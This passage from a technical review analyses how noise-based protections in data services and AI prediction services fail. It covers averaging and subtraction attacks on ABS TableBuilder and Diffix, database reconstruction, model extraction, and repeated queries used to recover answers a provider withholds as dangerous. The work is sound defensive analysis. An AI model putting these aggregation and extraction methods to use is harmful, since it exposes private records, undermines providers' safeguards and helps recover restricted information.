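where C(2r + 1, r) is the number of ways to choose r signals out of 2r + 1. This is positive whenever p lies between one half and one. Every larger odd bundle therefore has a different value, and the seller must compare the intended product with each of them, as well as with every mixture of different products. The list of conditions is infinite.

Choosing the most profitable prices would be hard even if the list were finite. Suppose a seller has data on three regions, A, B and C. Three buyers each want a different region and would pay $1 for it. A fourth buyer wants A and B, a fifth wants B and C, and each would pay $3 for the pair. If the seller offers every region separately for $1, he can't charge more than $2 for a pair, so he earns $7. If he refuses to sell B separately, he earns $2 from the buyers of A and C and $6 from the two pairs,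 or $8 in total, but the buyer who wants only B gets nothing.

On a larger map, the seller would want to offer as many single regions as possible without offering two neighbours, which is a classic hard problem in computer science. Wu and colleagues use this connection to prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best revenue in every case, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP. If a short formula describes an enormous number of states, efficient algorithms can't even guarantee a fixed fraction of the best revenue. Checking whether an existing price list satisfies the dominance rule is also hard in general, so a provider may be unable to audit a long list of products for reconstruction.

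### A price floor

Wu and colleagues make the problem manageable when there are only a few buyer types and a few possible actions. They first remove the cheapest products. In the guessing example, no information can be worth more than $50, because the buyer is right half the time without any. If every signal costs at least $2, a bundle of more than 25 costs more than $50, so no buyer would want it and the seller can ignore it. In general, if information is worth at most 1 and every product costs at least δ, the seller can ignore bundles of more than about 1/δ items. Removing the products priced below δ costs the seller less than δ per buyer on average.

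With two products and at most 25 items, there are 351 bundles to check, including the empty one. With eight products there are about 14 million, so the limit on buyer types is essential.

The algorithm then groups states with similar payoffs and solves an optimisation problem over the remaining bundles. At the resulting prices, some buyers may still be slightly better off with a bundle meant for someone else, so the algorithm reduces every price by the same small percentage. This saves buyers more money on expensive bundles, which moves those who are nearly indifferent towards them. Finally, the seller lists each buyer type's preferred bundle as a single product. The resulting price list is exactly arbitrage-free, and its revenue is within a chosen error ε of the best possible. For ε = 0.1, the floor is 2% of the largest possible payoff and the discount is 4%. The running time grows as 1/ε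 raised to a power proportional to the number of buyer types times the number of actions.

A price floor has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. The floor rules out free access, since users could collect free signals without limit. If nine in ten users would pay only a cent, removing their product costs the seller almost nothing but leaves them without a service. The floor also deters only buyers whose payoffs the seller has estimated correctly. Someone who could gain $50,000 from the answer might still buy thousands of signals at $2 each.

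A seller can prevent buyers from combining degraded answers by offering only complete information at a single price. Wu and colleagues prove that with n buyer types, this earns at least 1/n of the best possible revenue. If the highest value any buyer places on complete information is R times the lowest, it also earns at least 1/(1 + ln R) of the best possible revenue. With values from $1 to $100, the second bound guarantees about 18%. Some markets come arbitrarily close to each bound.

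### Results in simulated markets

Wu and colleagues tested their algorithm on four kinds of simulated market. In two, random formulas determined the buyers' payoffs, one over 200,000 separate states and the other over a continuous range. In the third, advertisers bought data about an audience before choosing an advertising template. In the fourth, retailers bought noisy versions of a demand-forecasting model to choose stock levels. They varied the number of buyer types from two to eight, with two or four actions, and repeated the runs five times where possible. They compared the algorithm's revenue with the revenue from selling only complete information at the best single price, which counts as 1 in the table.

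| Market | Revenue with 2 types and 2 actions | Revenue with 8 types and 4 actions | Upper limit in the larger market | Running time in the larger market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate states | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 21 seconds |
| Continuous states | 1.04 | 1.62 | 1.73 | 38 seconds |
| Advertising data | 0.96 | 1.24 | 1.57 | 186 seconds |
| Forecasting models | 1.11 | 1.39 | 1.67 | 146 seconds |

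The upper limit is the revenue if every buyer paid the full value of complete information, which may be impossible to reach. In the smaller advertising market, the algorithm did slightly worse on average than the single price, and its results varied widely between runs. This is consistent with the guarantee, because an error that is small relative to the largest possible payoff can be large relative to the revenue. For the two largest advertising and forecasting markets, the researchers had to accept a looser error tolerance of 0.1 to keep running times reasonable. In other test cases, built so that the best revenue was known, the algorithm reached 96.7% to 99.5% of it.

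The seller already knew what each product was worth to every buyer, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so the results show only that the prices can be computed for small markets.

### A service that answers open-ended questions

A company that sells answers from a language model would struggle to write down the prior, because it would have to list everything that might be true, with a probability for each possibility, for every question a user might ask. Small changes in the prior also matter. If the buyer in the guessing example already thinks one answer is 80% likely, a single 70% signal is worthless to him, because he would keep his first guess whichever answer it favored. The 90% signal is worth $10 instead of $40. Wu and colleagues let buyers differ in their payoffs but give them all the same prior. In practice, experts and novices who ask a model the same question start with very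 different knowledge.

The model protects a product only against the buyer types the seller has listed, and people with harmful purposes are unlikely to appear in market research. The algorithm also needs a short list of actions buyers might take. A retailer may choose among four stock levels, but someone who asks for a research plan can act on it in too many ways to list.

Wu and colleagues suggest a simpler description of an AI service, with separate grades for reasoning, coding, vision and safety. In each category, a bundle gets the highest grade of any product in it, and a shortest-path algorithm can quickly find price lists that allow arbitrage. But under this description, buying the same product twice adds nothing, so a provider who relied on it would overlook a buyer who purchases five cheap signals and takes the majority.

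A single seller can adjust all its prices together, but AI companies compete. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds from price data on 318 models on the marketplace OpenRouter that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cost on average 31.5 times as much as other models. If the cheaper models' answers were independent 70% signals of the same length, a buyer could get 31 of them for the price of one reasoning-model answer, and their majority would be right 99% of the time. In the guessing example, a seller who offers only the 90% signal at $20 would lose the buyer to a competitor offering the 70% signal at $2 unless he cut his price to $16.31. *Computational Arbitrage in AI Model Markets* studies a reseller that divides its spending between competing providers' models and undercuts the market. Its case study, on software repairs that customers can verify,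 finds such a business viable with two models.

Sellers can also reveal information through how they treat customers. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025) analyses a seller who knows the state of demand and uses it to set the terms of trade. If the state stays the same, a returning buyer gradually learns what the seller knows by seeing whether she receives the product each time. The seller may then be unable to sustain outcomes that it could achieve in a single interaction. The sellers in Wu and colleagues' model avoid this by fixing their price list in advance. An AI company that decides request by request which model will answer could reveal its criteria in the same way.

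Assuming independent errors overstates how much repetition helps with language models, because their repeated answers tend to share mistakes. Suppose a cheap model is right 90% of the time on three quarters of all questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of five answers is right only 74.6% of the time, compared with 83.7% if errors were independent, and no number of repetitions can raise accuracy above 75%. At $2 each, five answers bring a net gain of $14.57, so the buyer does better with the expensive signal at $20. A seller who set prices assuming independent errors would then charge more than necessary for the cheap answers or less than necessary for the expensive one.

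The algorithm sometimes relies on errors that stay the same. When it has to divide a group of states more finely than the states allow, it attaches a random label to the true state and uses that label to choose the signal's probabilities. The label must stay fixed across all purchases, because if the seller drew a new one for each account, the buyer would no longer face the bundles that the algorithm had checked.

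## Statistical services that repeat the same noise

Under the price lists described so far, the seller draws new noise for every purchase. A provider can instead use fixed noise, which it computes from the question, so asking again returns the same noise. Some statistical services do this because they hold records about people that must stay hidden no matter how much an analyst would pay.

Two answers that contain the same noise have correlation r = 1. The variance of the average of n such answers is therefore

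s(1 + (1 − 1) / n) = s.

An answer with variance 10 still has variance 10 after a user repeats the question a thousand times. Opening more accounts doesn't reduce it either, because the noise doesn't depend on who asks. The service can repeat the noise without storing past answers by feeding the question and a secret key into a pseudo-random number generator, a program that always turns the same input into the same random-looking output.

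The difficulty lies with questions that are similar but not identical. Suppose an analyst asks how many people in a village have an illness, and then how many people other than Bob have it. The difference between the two answers has variance

s + s − 2rs = 2s(1 − r).

If both answers contain the same noise, the noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and the difference reveals Bob's health exactly. The service can prevent that by adding different noise to the second answer, but each new draw of noise also helps users average the noise out.

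### Census counts in Australia

TableBuilder, an online tool of the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), lets users build tables from census data. Its algorithm adds a random whole number between −r and r to each count, where r is the largest distortion, and returns zero for very small counts. The noise depends on which people the count includes. If the Redfern residents in a dataset are exactly the people in their twenties, questions about either group get the same noise. Rewording a question therefore gains nothing as long as it selects the same people.

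In *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, Hassan Jameel Asghar and Dali Kaafar of Macquarie University showed that an analyst can still average the noise away. A suburb's population equals its men plus its women, and also its residents under 40 plus those aged 40 or over. Both sums have the same true value, but their noise differs because they use different groups. The number of such sums grows quickly with the number of groups. There are 2,047 ways to divide twelve age groups into two sets.

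If all whole numbers from −r to r are equally likely, the noise in one count has variance r(r + 1)/3. A sum of two counts has twice that, so the average of k sums has variance

2r(r + 1) / (3k).

For r = 2 and k = 200, the error variance is 0.02. The typical error is then about 0.14, and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the wrong count about once in 2,500 times.

Asghar and Kaafar tested the method on 600,000 artificial records, using a programming interface to the TableBuilder algorithm with r = 2. The interface withheld counts of four or less. With 100 queries per count, they recovered more than 96% of 107 counts exactly. With 400 queries per count, they recovered all of them, including the six the interface had withheld. Counts of one are the most sensitive, because someone with a little background knowledge may be able to name that person.

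They then tried to recover the number of people of each age among 32,561 people from the 1994 US census. The table gives the share of the 111 counts that they recovered exactly, averaged over 100 runs.

| Largest distortion | 100 queries per count | 200 queries | 400 queries | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 93.0% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ±3 | 80.9% | 93.6% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| ±5 | 63.3% | 79.3% | 88.4% | 93.4% |

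More noise slows recovery but doesn't stop it, and other noise distributions within the same limits would do no better. Keeping the size of the noise, r, secret doesn't help much either. The researchers calculate that an attacker can find any r up to 10 with a probability of about 90%, using up to 1,000 queries. They recommend publishing r so that honest analysts can allow for the error.

For ethical reasons, Asghar and Kaafar did not attack the real census data. The ABS called their claims "incorrect and alarmist" in its *Response to criticism of ABS TableBuilder tool* (2019). A further statement, *ABS response to TableBuilder article*, said that the agency also groups characteristics such as occupation, removes dates of birth and monitors patterns of use, and that it had not told the researchers about all its protections. According to Asghar and Kaafar, the ABS acknowledged to them that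 the attack relates to TableBuilder and said it would limit queries per user, offer unregistered guests only highly aggregated data and audit the usage logs. According to iTnews' *Algorithm flaw meant Census responses could be identified*, the ABS said it had addressed the vulnerability. The tool was still open to registered users in September 2022, when the agency's *Privacy Impact Assessment TableBuilder development* (2022) recommended that the ABS implement the results of its security assessments.

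The experiments show that the noise alone does not protect the counts. The live service's other controls might have stopped an attacker, but the ABS disclosed them only in part. Such controls are hard to set. For noise of ±2 to remain effective, a query limit would have to be below 100, which would hamper ordinary research. Auditing queries is also unreliable, because someone studying the balance of men and women across occupations may submit the same queries as an attacker. Detecting every harmful combination of queries is also computationally hard in general.

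### Layers of noise in a commercial service

Diffix is a commercial service that the company Aircloak developed with researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. It sits between an analyst and a database and withholds counts that cover too few people. Its developers promised unlimited queries with little noise.

*Diffix-Birch* (2018), a design paper for one version of Diffix, describes two kinds of noise for each condition in a question. Static noise depends only on the condition, so "age = 37" contributes the same amount to every answer, which protects against averaging. Dynamic noise also depends on the set of people selected, which protects against subtraction. A count of men aged 37 in one postcode has three conditions, so it contains six noise values. Each has variance 1, so the total variance is 6.

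The averaging method that worked on the TableBuilder algorithm fails against static noise. Asghar and Kaafar point out that all the sums about one postcode share the noise for that postcode, so averaging them doesn't remove it. This shared noise is the part of the correlation formula that never shrinks. But an analyst can remove it by subtracting one answer from another.

*When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) found that the noise left after subtracting one answer from another can reveal private information. Suppose two questions select the same people, except that one also includes Bob if he has a certain private attribute. If he doesn't have it, the two groups are identical, so most of their dynamic noise is too, and it cancels. If he does, the dynamic noise differs. When the researchers knew five other facts about a person, the difference between the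 answers had a variance of 2 if the person lacked the attribute and 12 if they had it. Each difference was too noisy to reveal the attribute directly, but the researchers could infer it from how widely the differences varied.

This method reached 92.6% accuracy on an artificial dataset that suited it, but only 64% to 69% on four more realistic ones. Aircloak acknowledged the attack but replied that real datasets rarely met its assumptions. The researchers then developed a second method that needs weaker assumptions and checks them automatically. It uses questions with redundant conditions, which change the noise but not the people selected.

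In tests on 1,000 randomly chosen people from each of four datasets (two extracts from US censuses, a set of credit card applications and a collection of simulated phone records), the second method correctly inferred a private yes-or-no attribute for 87.0% to 97.0% of the people. A version that asked at most 32 questions about each person made inferences about 55.4% of people and was right about 91.7% of those, so a limit on queries would have to be very low to stop it.

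The method requires background knowledge, and in these tests the researchers knew between 6 and 40 facts about each person. They used their own implementation of Diffix instead of the live product. But the method did about as well when they replaced the private attribute in one census dataset with random values, so its success did not come from guessing that attribute from the others.

Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, attacked the production system in a test environment that Aircloak opened to researchers. From December 2017 to May 2018, the company offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. Cohen and Nissim tried to find out which of 827 real loans from a Czech bank had a particular status. They obtained counts for many nearly random groups of clients, with noise that had a standard deviation of 4, and computed which set of records best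 fitted all the counts. With 3,500 queries for each range of client numbers, they reconstructed four ranges of 73 to 142 loans without error.

They had to know the clients' identification numbers in advance, although a simulation suggested that an attacker could recover most of them too. In other simulations with 100 records and the same noise, 1,150 queries gave more than 95% accuracy and 2,050 gave more than 99%.

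Aircloak announced that it had fixed both vulnerabilities, but Cohen and Nissim had not examined the changes when they published. *Specification of Diffix Dogwood* (Francis, 2021) lists the restrictions in a later version. Special rules apply to any column in which at least 80% of the values belong to one person each, because analysts could use it to pick out individuals. An analyst may exclude a value from a count only if it is among the 200 most common in its column and at least ten people share it. Numerical ranges must have preset widths, so ages 10 to 15 are allowed but 10 to 13 are not. *Diffix Elm*, a simpler successor, does not let analysts specify which people an answer includes. Each version kept fixed noise but allowed fewer kinds of question.

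### How much noise any service needs

In both systems, analysts could ask different questions with related true answers but unrelated noise. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim had proved in 2003 that this problem is general, because answers to enough questions reveal nearly the whole database if the noise is too small.

In one model of a statistical service, a database holds a 0 or a 1 for each of n people. An analyst can ask how many people in any group have a 1, and every answer is within E of the true count. According to *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020), an analyst who asks about every possible group can rebuild the database with at most 4E errors. With 1,000 people and answers off by at most 10, the analyst can get at least 960 records right.

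In the proof, the analyst picks any candidate database that fits every answer to within E. For the group of people who have a true 1 but a 0 in the candidate, the true count and the candidate's count differ by the size of the group. Both counts lie within E of the answer the analyst received, so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument limits the people with a true 0 but a 1 in the candidate to 2E, so the candidate is wrong about at most 4E people.

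Asking about every group is impossible in practice, because even 100 people form about 10³⁰ groups. The second result shows that about n log² n random questions are enough to rebuild all but a small fraction of a large database if the error is well below the square root of n. For a million people, the square root is 1,000, so an error can be much larger than the ±2 in the TableBuilder experiment and still be too small to prevent rebuilding.

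The theorem applies to any errors within its size limit, however they arise, so it also covers services that repeat the same noise.

The Dinur–Nissim method assumes that analysts can choose their groups freely. TableBuilder does not allow this, and Asghar and Kaafar say it is unclear how anyone could apply the method to it. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) adds that the theorem doesn't mean that every database can be uniquely reconstructed, since many databases may fit the same statistics. A service can also keep its noise level constant if it fixes the total number of answers it will ever publish.

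Statistical agencies nevertheless took the result seriously. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) argues that the result "sounded the death knell" for the methods that agencies typically used. According to Cohen and Nissim, the US Census Bureau chose differential privacy for the 2020 census in large part because of the risk of reconstruction.

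### A budget for all questions together

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the combined answers to all of an analyst's questions. The service sets a total privacy budget, and each new answer uses part of it. Once the budget runs out, the service gives no new answers.

The noise in each answer must therefore grow with the number of answers the service intends to give. If a single answer would need noise with variance s, giving each of t answers independent Gaussian noise with variance ts is enough, because averaging all t of them only brings the variance back to s. Asghar and Kaafar reach the same rule by studying an attack, which a service can withstand only if its largest distortion grows with the square root of the number of queries.

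Like any limit on queries, the budget has to cover everyone who might pool their results. Gadotti and colleagues note that organisations often avoid differential privacy because it is hard to choose a budget and implement the method correctly, and that programming errors can break its guarantee in practice.

Fixed noise is still useful under such a budget, because repeating an earlier answer reveals nothing new and so uses no more of the budget.

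### Questions in ordinary language

These results come from databases, but they suggest that fixed noise would protect a language model only weakly. A provider could derive the noise from the exact text of a request, so that repeating it returned the same degraded answer. But a user could get new noise by rewording the request. If the full model would give the same number for every wording, averaging the answers would remove this noise as easily as noise that changed with every request, leaving only the full model's own mistakes.

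To prevent this, the provider would have to add the same noise to its answers to all requests that mean the same thing. TableBuilder can do something similar because it can identify exactly which people a count includes. An English sentence doesn't correspond to a list like this, and a program that judges whether two sentences mean the same thing will make mistakes that a user can search for. Services that return a prediction for a fixed form of input have a narrower version of this problem.

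A user could get around even a perfect test of meaning by asking different questions with related answers, as Asghar and Kaafar did. Diffix dealt with such questions by restricting its query language, but a general-purpose assistant that accepted only approved forms of question would lose much of its value. A budget is also harder to define for a language model, because the provider wants to withhold knowledge that isn't confined to one person's record. The provider would have to limit something else, such as how much a set of answers may raise a user's confidence in a forbidden fact.

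## Prediction services that distort outputs to prevent copying

A service that labels photographs accepts inputs in a fixed form, so it can recognise an exact repeat more easily than a chatbot can recognise a reworded question. But its provider also faces model extraction, in which a customer submits many inputs and uses the outputs to train a copy of the model for far less than the original cost. AI companies have reported large extraction campaigns against their language models, but much of the research on defences concerns image classifiers.

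### What a copier learns from probabilities

A classifier usually returns a probability for every label. For a photograph of a dog, it might return 92% for "dog", 5% for "cat" and 1% for "ship". Most customers use only the top label. Someone copying the classifier can also use the smaller probabilities, because they show which labels resemble each other. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) explain in *ADS-C* that copies trained on the full set of probabilities are usually better than those trained on top labels alone.

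A provider can distort the smaller probabilities and leave the top label unchanged, which should hurt copiers more than ordinary customers. Ullah and Khojasteh propose that any such defence should have to reduce the copy's accuracy by more than one percentage point for every point that the service itself loses. A defence that fails this test is no more useful than serving a worse model.

A prediction service can add fresh random distortion to each answer, or distortion that depends only on the input. If the distortion is fresh each time and averages zero, a customer can average it out by sending the same input repeatedly.

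### The query-budget argument

In *CREDIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) defend random noise against this objection. Their service adds Gaussian noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network computes to summarise an input. The noise is meant to help prove ownership rather than prevent copying. The provider measures how much information a suspect model's embeddings share with its own, and treats a high value as evidence of copying. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, this method perfectly separated copies from independently trained models for four network designs. The noise lowered the service's accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

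Shen and colleagues argue that averaging repeated answers is a poor strategy for a copier, because a copy needs many different inputs and each repeat uses a query that could have gone to a new one. They fixed the total number of queries, varied the number of repeats and measured the copy's accuracy.

| Times each input was sent | Different inputs, as a share of all queries | Accuracy of the copy |
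|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 25% | 28.3% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 17.2% |

The table shows how much a copier loses by giving up variety, but the experiment includes no copy trained on noise-free answers, so the table does not show how much the noise hinders copying.

A copier has another reason not to repeat queries, which is that training already averages out noise. Suppose a model multiplies its input x by an unknown number w, and the service adds noise with variance s to each result. A copier who fits w to n answers by least squares gets an estimate with variance

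s / (x₁² + … + xₙ²).

If the inputs are equally large, the variance is s/(nx²) whether they are all the same or different. A model with many unknown numbers requires many different inputs, and the copier can reduce the noise while collecting them. The budget argument is therefore a sound reason not to repeat inputs, but it also means that noise centred on zero is a weak barrier to copying.

### When a few repeats pay off

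Repetition can still help a user who needs a few accurate comparisons more than variety. Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026) tested this in *RobPI* in a different setting, a service that classifies encrypted images. There, a malicious customer makes small changes to an image until the service mislabels it, perhaps to pass a face-recognition check. He uses the service's scores to tell whether each change helped, so the service adds noise to them.

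Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reverses the apparent direction of a 0.05 change in score about 36% of the time, according to the earlier formula for noise added to a language model's scores. Honest customers notice little, because the top label on CIFAR-10 usually leads the next one by more than 0.5, and the noise overturns a lead of 0.5 only about once in 5,000 times. If the customer averages four answers for each version of the image, he gets the direction wrong only 24% of the time, but he can test only a quarter as many changes with the same number of queries.

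The best number of repeats depends on which effect is stronger. Xue and colleagues tried one to five repeats on CIFAR-10 and on a set of images for diagnosing diabetic eye disease. The table shows the share of manipulation attempts that failed. The customer wants a specific wrong label in a targeted attempt and any wrong label in an untargeted one.

| Repeats | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | Eye images, untargeted | Eye images, targeted |
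|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4% | 91.9% | 66.4% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 87.0% | 58.5% | 71.9% |
| 3 | 59.1% | 83.5% | 60.9% | 79.0% |
| 4 | 54.8% | 87.3% | 69.1% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 61.9% | 92.0% | 71.7% | 89.4% |

In every column, the defence is weakest when the customer sends each query two, three or four times. For targeted attempts on the eye images, sending each query twice raised his success rate from 11% to 28% with the same total number of queries. By five repeats the advantage had mostly gone, because a customer with 300 queries can then test only 60 changes. With a larger allowance, the advantage would have lasted through more repeats, but the experiment kept the allowance fixed.

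Xue and colleagues also tested two countermeasures, using the number of repeats that had weakened the defence most. One gave the noise an average of 3 instead of zero. On CIFAR-10, this raised the failure rate of targeted attempts from 83.5% to over 90%, with almost no loss of accuracy for honest users. It is unclear why this worked. Averaging does not remove a constant offset, but the offset cancels when the customer subtracts one score from another, so it should not have helped.

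The other countermeasure adds the noise one layer earlier in the network. Networks for encrypted data often square numbers between layers, and noise that is squared leaves a bias that averaging can't remove, as in the earlier example of a model that returns w². With the noise added there, targeted attempts failed 85.8% of the time, but the service's accuracy fell from 74.6% to 70.8%.

### One valuable answer

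The budget argument assumes that the user wants to copy the whole model. Suppose instead that a customer with 5,000 queries needs an accurate answer to one question. Sending it a hundred times and averaging the answers cuts the noise variance to a hundredth and uses 2% of the allowance. The customer could do the same for fifty questions.

The mathematics of ownership verification leads to the same conclusion. Shen and colleagues prove that noisy embeddings of n inputs can share at most

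nΔ² / (2σ²)

units of information with those inputs, where σ² is the variance of the noise and Δ limits how far apart two embeddings can be. If a customer with a fixed number of queries sends each input m times, he can ask about only n/m inputs, but averaging reduces the noise variance to σ²/m. The two changes cancel, so the limit stays the same. It therefore restricts how much he can learn in total, while leaving him free to learn a few answers precisely instead of many roughly.

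That choice would hurt a copier but not someone who wants a single restricted answer, so the budget argument offers almost no protection to a provider that withholds an answer because it is dangerous.

The argument also fails when copiers can easily get more queries. A copier with ten times the query allowance, perhaps spread over several accounts, can send every input ten times and still cover just as many different inputs.

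### Blocking repeats

Some providers may try to stop repeated queries directly. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (Forough and Haddadi, 2025) presents DynaNoise, a method that depends on this to protect the people in the training data. If a hospital's diagnostic model gives unusually confident answers about a patient's record, an outsider may conclude that the hospital trained the model on that record, and so that the patient has been to the hospital.

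DynaNoise adds more noise to more confident answers. It gives each answer a risk score R between 0 and 1, where 1 means complete confidence, and adds noise with variance

s(1 + aR)

to the scores from which the service computes its probabilities. The provider chooses s and a. On CIFAR-10, six methods of guessing who was in the training data were right 61% to 64% of the time without the defence, and 50% to 53% with it. Guessing at random gives 50%. The model's own accuracy fell only from 78.8% to 78.1%. On a harder set of images the protection was less consistent, and one method was still right 59.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% before.

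These tests assume that few users, if any, send the same query twice. Forough and Haddadi acknowledge that a user could average out the noise by sending repeated or very similar queries. By the averaging law, the riskiest answers lose their extra protection once a user averages 1 + a repeats of the same query, because that average is as precise as a single answer with R = 0.

Forough and Haddadi suggest several remedies but test none of them. A service could store its first noisy answer to a query and return it whenever the same query arrives. But a slightly altered image would still receive new noise, much as related questions did in the statistical services.

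It could also add more noise each time a query returns, but the increase has to be steep. If the k-th answer has variance ks, the precisions add up to

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …) / s,

which grows slowly but without limit. A user would need 12,367 repeats to gain ten times the precision of the first answer. If every repeat doubles the variance instead, the total precision never exceeds 2/s. Either rule works only if the service counts repeats across all accounts.

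The remaining suggestions are query limits and software that looks for suspicious patterns. Ullah and Khojasteh point out that such monitoring often assumes that copiers send unusual inputs. A copier with ordinary data sends ordinary inputs and can spread them over many accounts.

### A distortion that depends only on the input

Ullah and Khojasteh argue that a user can undo any defence that draws new randomness for each query by repeating the query and combining the answers. Their own method computes the distortion from the input, so repeating an identical query returns the same probabilities. They did not test this experimentally, but it follows from the design.

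The method adapts antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues introduced for language models in 2025. Distillation is another name for training one model on the outputs of another. The provider keeps a small hidden model, the proxy, as a stand-in for the copier's model. It then makes two altered versions of the proxy, one slightly worse at imitating the service and one slightly better. For each label y, it calculates

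D(y) = (log p₊(y) − log p₋(y)) / (2ε),

where p₊ is the probability from the worse version, p₋ is the probability from the better one, and ε is the size of the alteration. A positive D means that learning to favour y would push a copy towards the worse version. The service adds λD(y) to the logarithm of each label's probability, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number λ sets the strength of the distortion.

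This distortion fails the one-for-one test when applied unchanged to image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, a strength of λ = 0.5 lowered the copy's accuracy by 5.9 percentage points and the service's by 12.2. The distortion does not depend on how far the top label leads, so it overturns close decisions first.

Ullah and Khojasteh therefore set a separate limit for each input. Suppose the top label leads a rival by g, measured in logarithms of probability, and each unit of strength closes the gap by c. The rival catches up at λ = g/c. The service keeps a small margin m in reserve and uses no strength above

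(g − m) / c

for any rival that is gaining. With g = 2, c = 4 and m = 0.05, the limit is 0.4875, just short of the 0.5 at which the label would change. If the lead is already smaller than m, the service leaves the answer undistorted. The top label therefore never changes, and the service's accuracy stays exactly the same.

The researchers sent each image to the service once and trained copies on the resulting 50,000 or 100,000 answers. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 categories.

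| Dataset | Copy trained on original probabilities | Copy trained on distorted probabilities | Copy trained on top labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.4% | 51.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.3% | 30.0% | 47.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 47.8% | 34.5% | not reported |

Copies trained on the distorted probabilities lose 13 to 30 percentage points of accuracy. To do the same damage, the version without the limit would have had to lower the service's own accuracy by 22 to 33 points. But a copier who knows about the defence can avoid it by ignoring the probabilities and training only on the top labels, which loses almost no accuracy. The original probabilities gave copiers hardly any advantage over the top labels in these tests, because the models put nearly all the probability on one label.

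The distortion also harms some honest users. Someone who uses the probabilities to estimate risk gets the same wrong numbers every time and can't correct them by asking again.

The provider has to make some labels wrong to hurt copiers who use only the labels. One optional setting limits the distortion on only 90% of inputs and applies it in full to the rest. On CIFAR-100, at λ = 3, this reduced the service's accuracy by 6.4 points and the label-only copy's accuracy from 47.0% to 38.5%. On CIFAR-10, the service lost 7.9 points and the copy lost only slightly more, 8.5. The service chooses which inputs get the full distortion once, so affected customers get the same wrong label however often they ask.

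Another setting distorts every answer by at least a set amount. It lowered the service's score by 0.30 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.16 on CIFAR-10, and it made almost no difference to the copies.

The effect of choosing inputs at random depends on what counts as the same input. If changing one pixel leads to a new draw, nine in ten slightly altered versions of a photograph would still get the protected label, and most of them would probably be right. Ullah and Khojasteh do not test this case.

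### Charging for what a query reveals

A provider can require more computation for informative queries instead of distorting its answers. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022), by Adam Dziedzic and co-authors, proposed making a user's computer solve a puzzle before the user can read a prediction. The puzzle becomes harder as the user's queries reveal more about the model, which the scheme measures with tools from differential privacy. The paper reported that the scheme could increase a copier's computing effort up to a hundredfold, while at most doubling that of ordinary users.

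Such a scheme leaves the answers intact, and it suits the goal of protecting a whole model because a copier has to gather a great deal of information. But a copier with enough computing power can still do the computation it requires. The scheme also measures how much a query reveals about the model, which may have little to do with how valuable the answer is. A single ordinary-looking question reveals little about the model and so requires little computation, even if the answer is one that the provider most wants to withhold.

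Later researchers have used measures of information for other purposes. Ullah and Khojasteh cite two methods that use information theory to alter answers, *ModelGuard* (2024) and a 2026 method that compresses the outputs of language models. They note that such methods make the service less useful to ordinary customers. Shen and colleagues use shared information to identify a copy after someone has made it. Ullah and Khojasteh's review of defences covers retraining, monitoring, watermarks and distortion, but no scheme that charges by the query.

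### Distorting text

A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, then uses these probabilities to pick one at random. Antidistillation sampling adds λD to the logarithms of the probabilities before the model picks, which makes it more likely to choose tokens that would make a copy worse. The method is designed for reasoning traces, the steps a model writes before its final answer.

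Someone copying a classifier sees all of its distorted probabilities at once, while someone reading a language model's text sees only the tokens the model picked. The reader can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but the estimates settle on the distorted values, because the distortion is the same each time the model reaches the same point in the text.

The strength of the distortion determines what a majority vote reveals. Suppose the original model picks token A with probability 70% and token B with probability 30%, and D is 0 for A and 1 for B.

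| Strength λ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Winner of a large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 30.0% | A |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 41.4% | A |
| 1 | 46.2% | 53.8% | B |

The winner of the vote changes at λ = log(7/3), or about 0.85. Repetition recovers the original model's preferred token below that strength, but makes the wrong token look more certain above it. A provider that wants honest users to receive correct final answers, however, has to keep those answers more likely than any alternative, so a user can recover them by taking a vote. Antidistillation sampling can therefore make text worse as training material, but it can't hide a single short answer that honest users are meant to receive.

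A copier who drew unlimited samples of a one-token answer would learn its distorted probabilities exactly, and a classifier returns the same information in a single query. In the classifier experiments, copies trained on distorted probabilities were much worse. This suggests that distortion can still harm a copy however many samples the copier collects, if the copier trains on all of them. It fails if the copier keeps only the most common answer, because the training data is then the same as the label-only copier's.

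These results may not carry over to long texts. Forough and Haddadi included one language task, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and Shen and colleagues ran one test on sentence embeddings. Neither task involves a model that writes text. The budget argument is also weaker for such models. A classifier that receives the same photograph twice returns the same answer with different noise, but a language model that receives the same question twice may write two different solutions. A copier can train on both, so the second query isn't wasted.

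## Voting among answers from cheaper language models

A user who wants one good answer rather than a copy of the whole model can't average texts like numbers, because mixing sentences from solutions that use different approaches usually produces nonsense. Users therefore extract something simpler from each text and combine those extracts.

### Final answers and pooled probabilities

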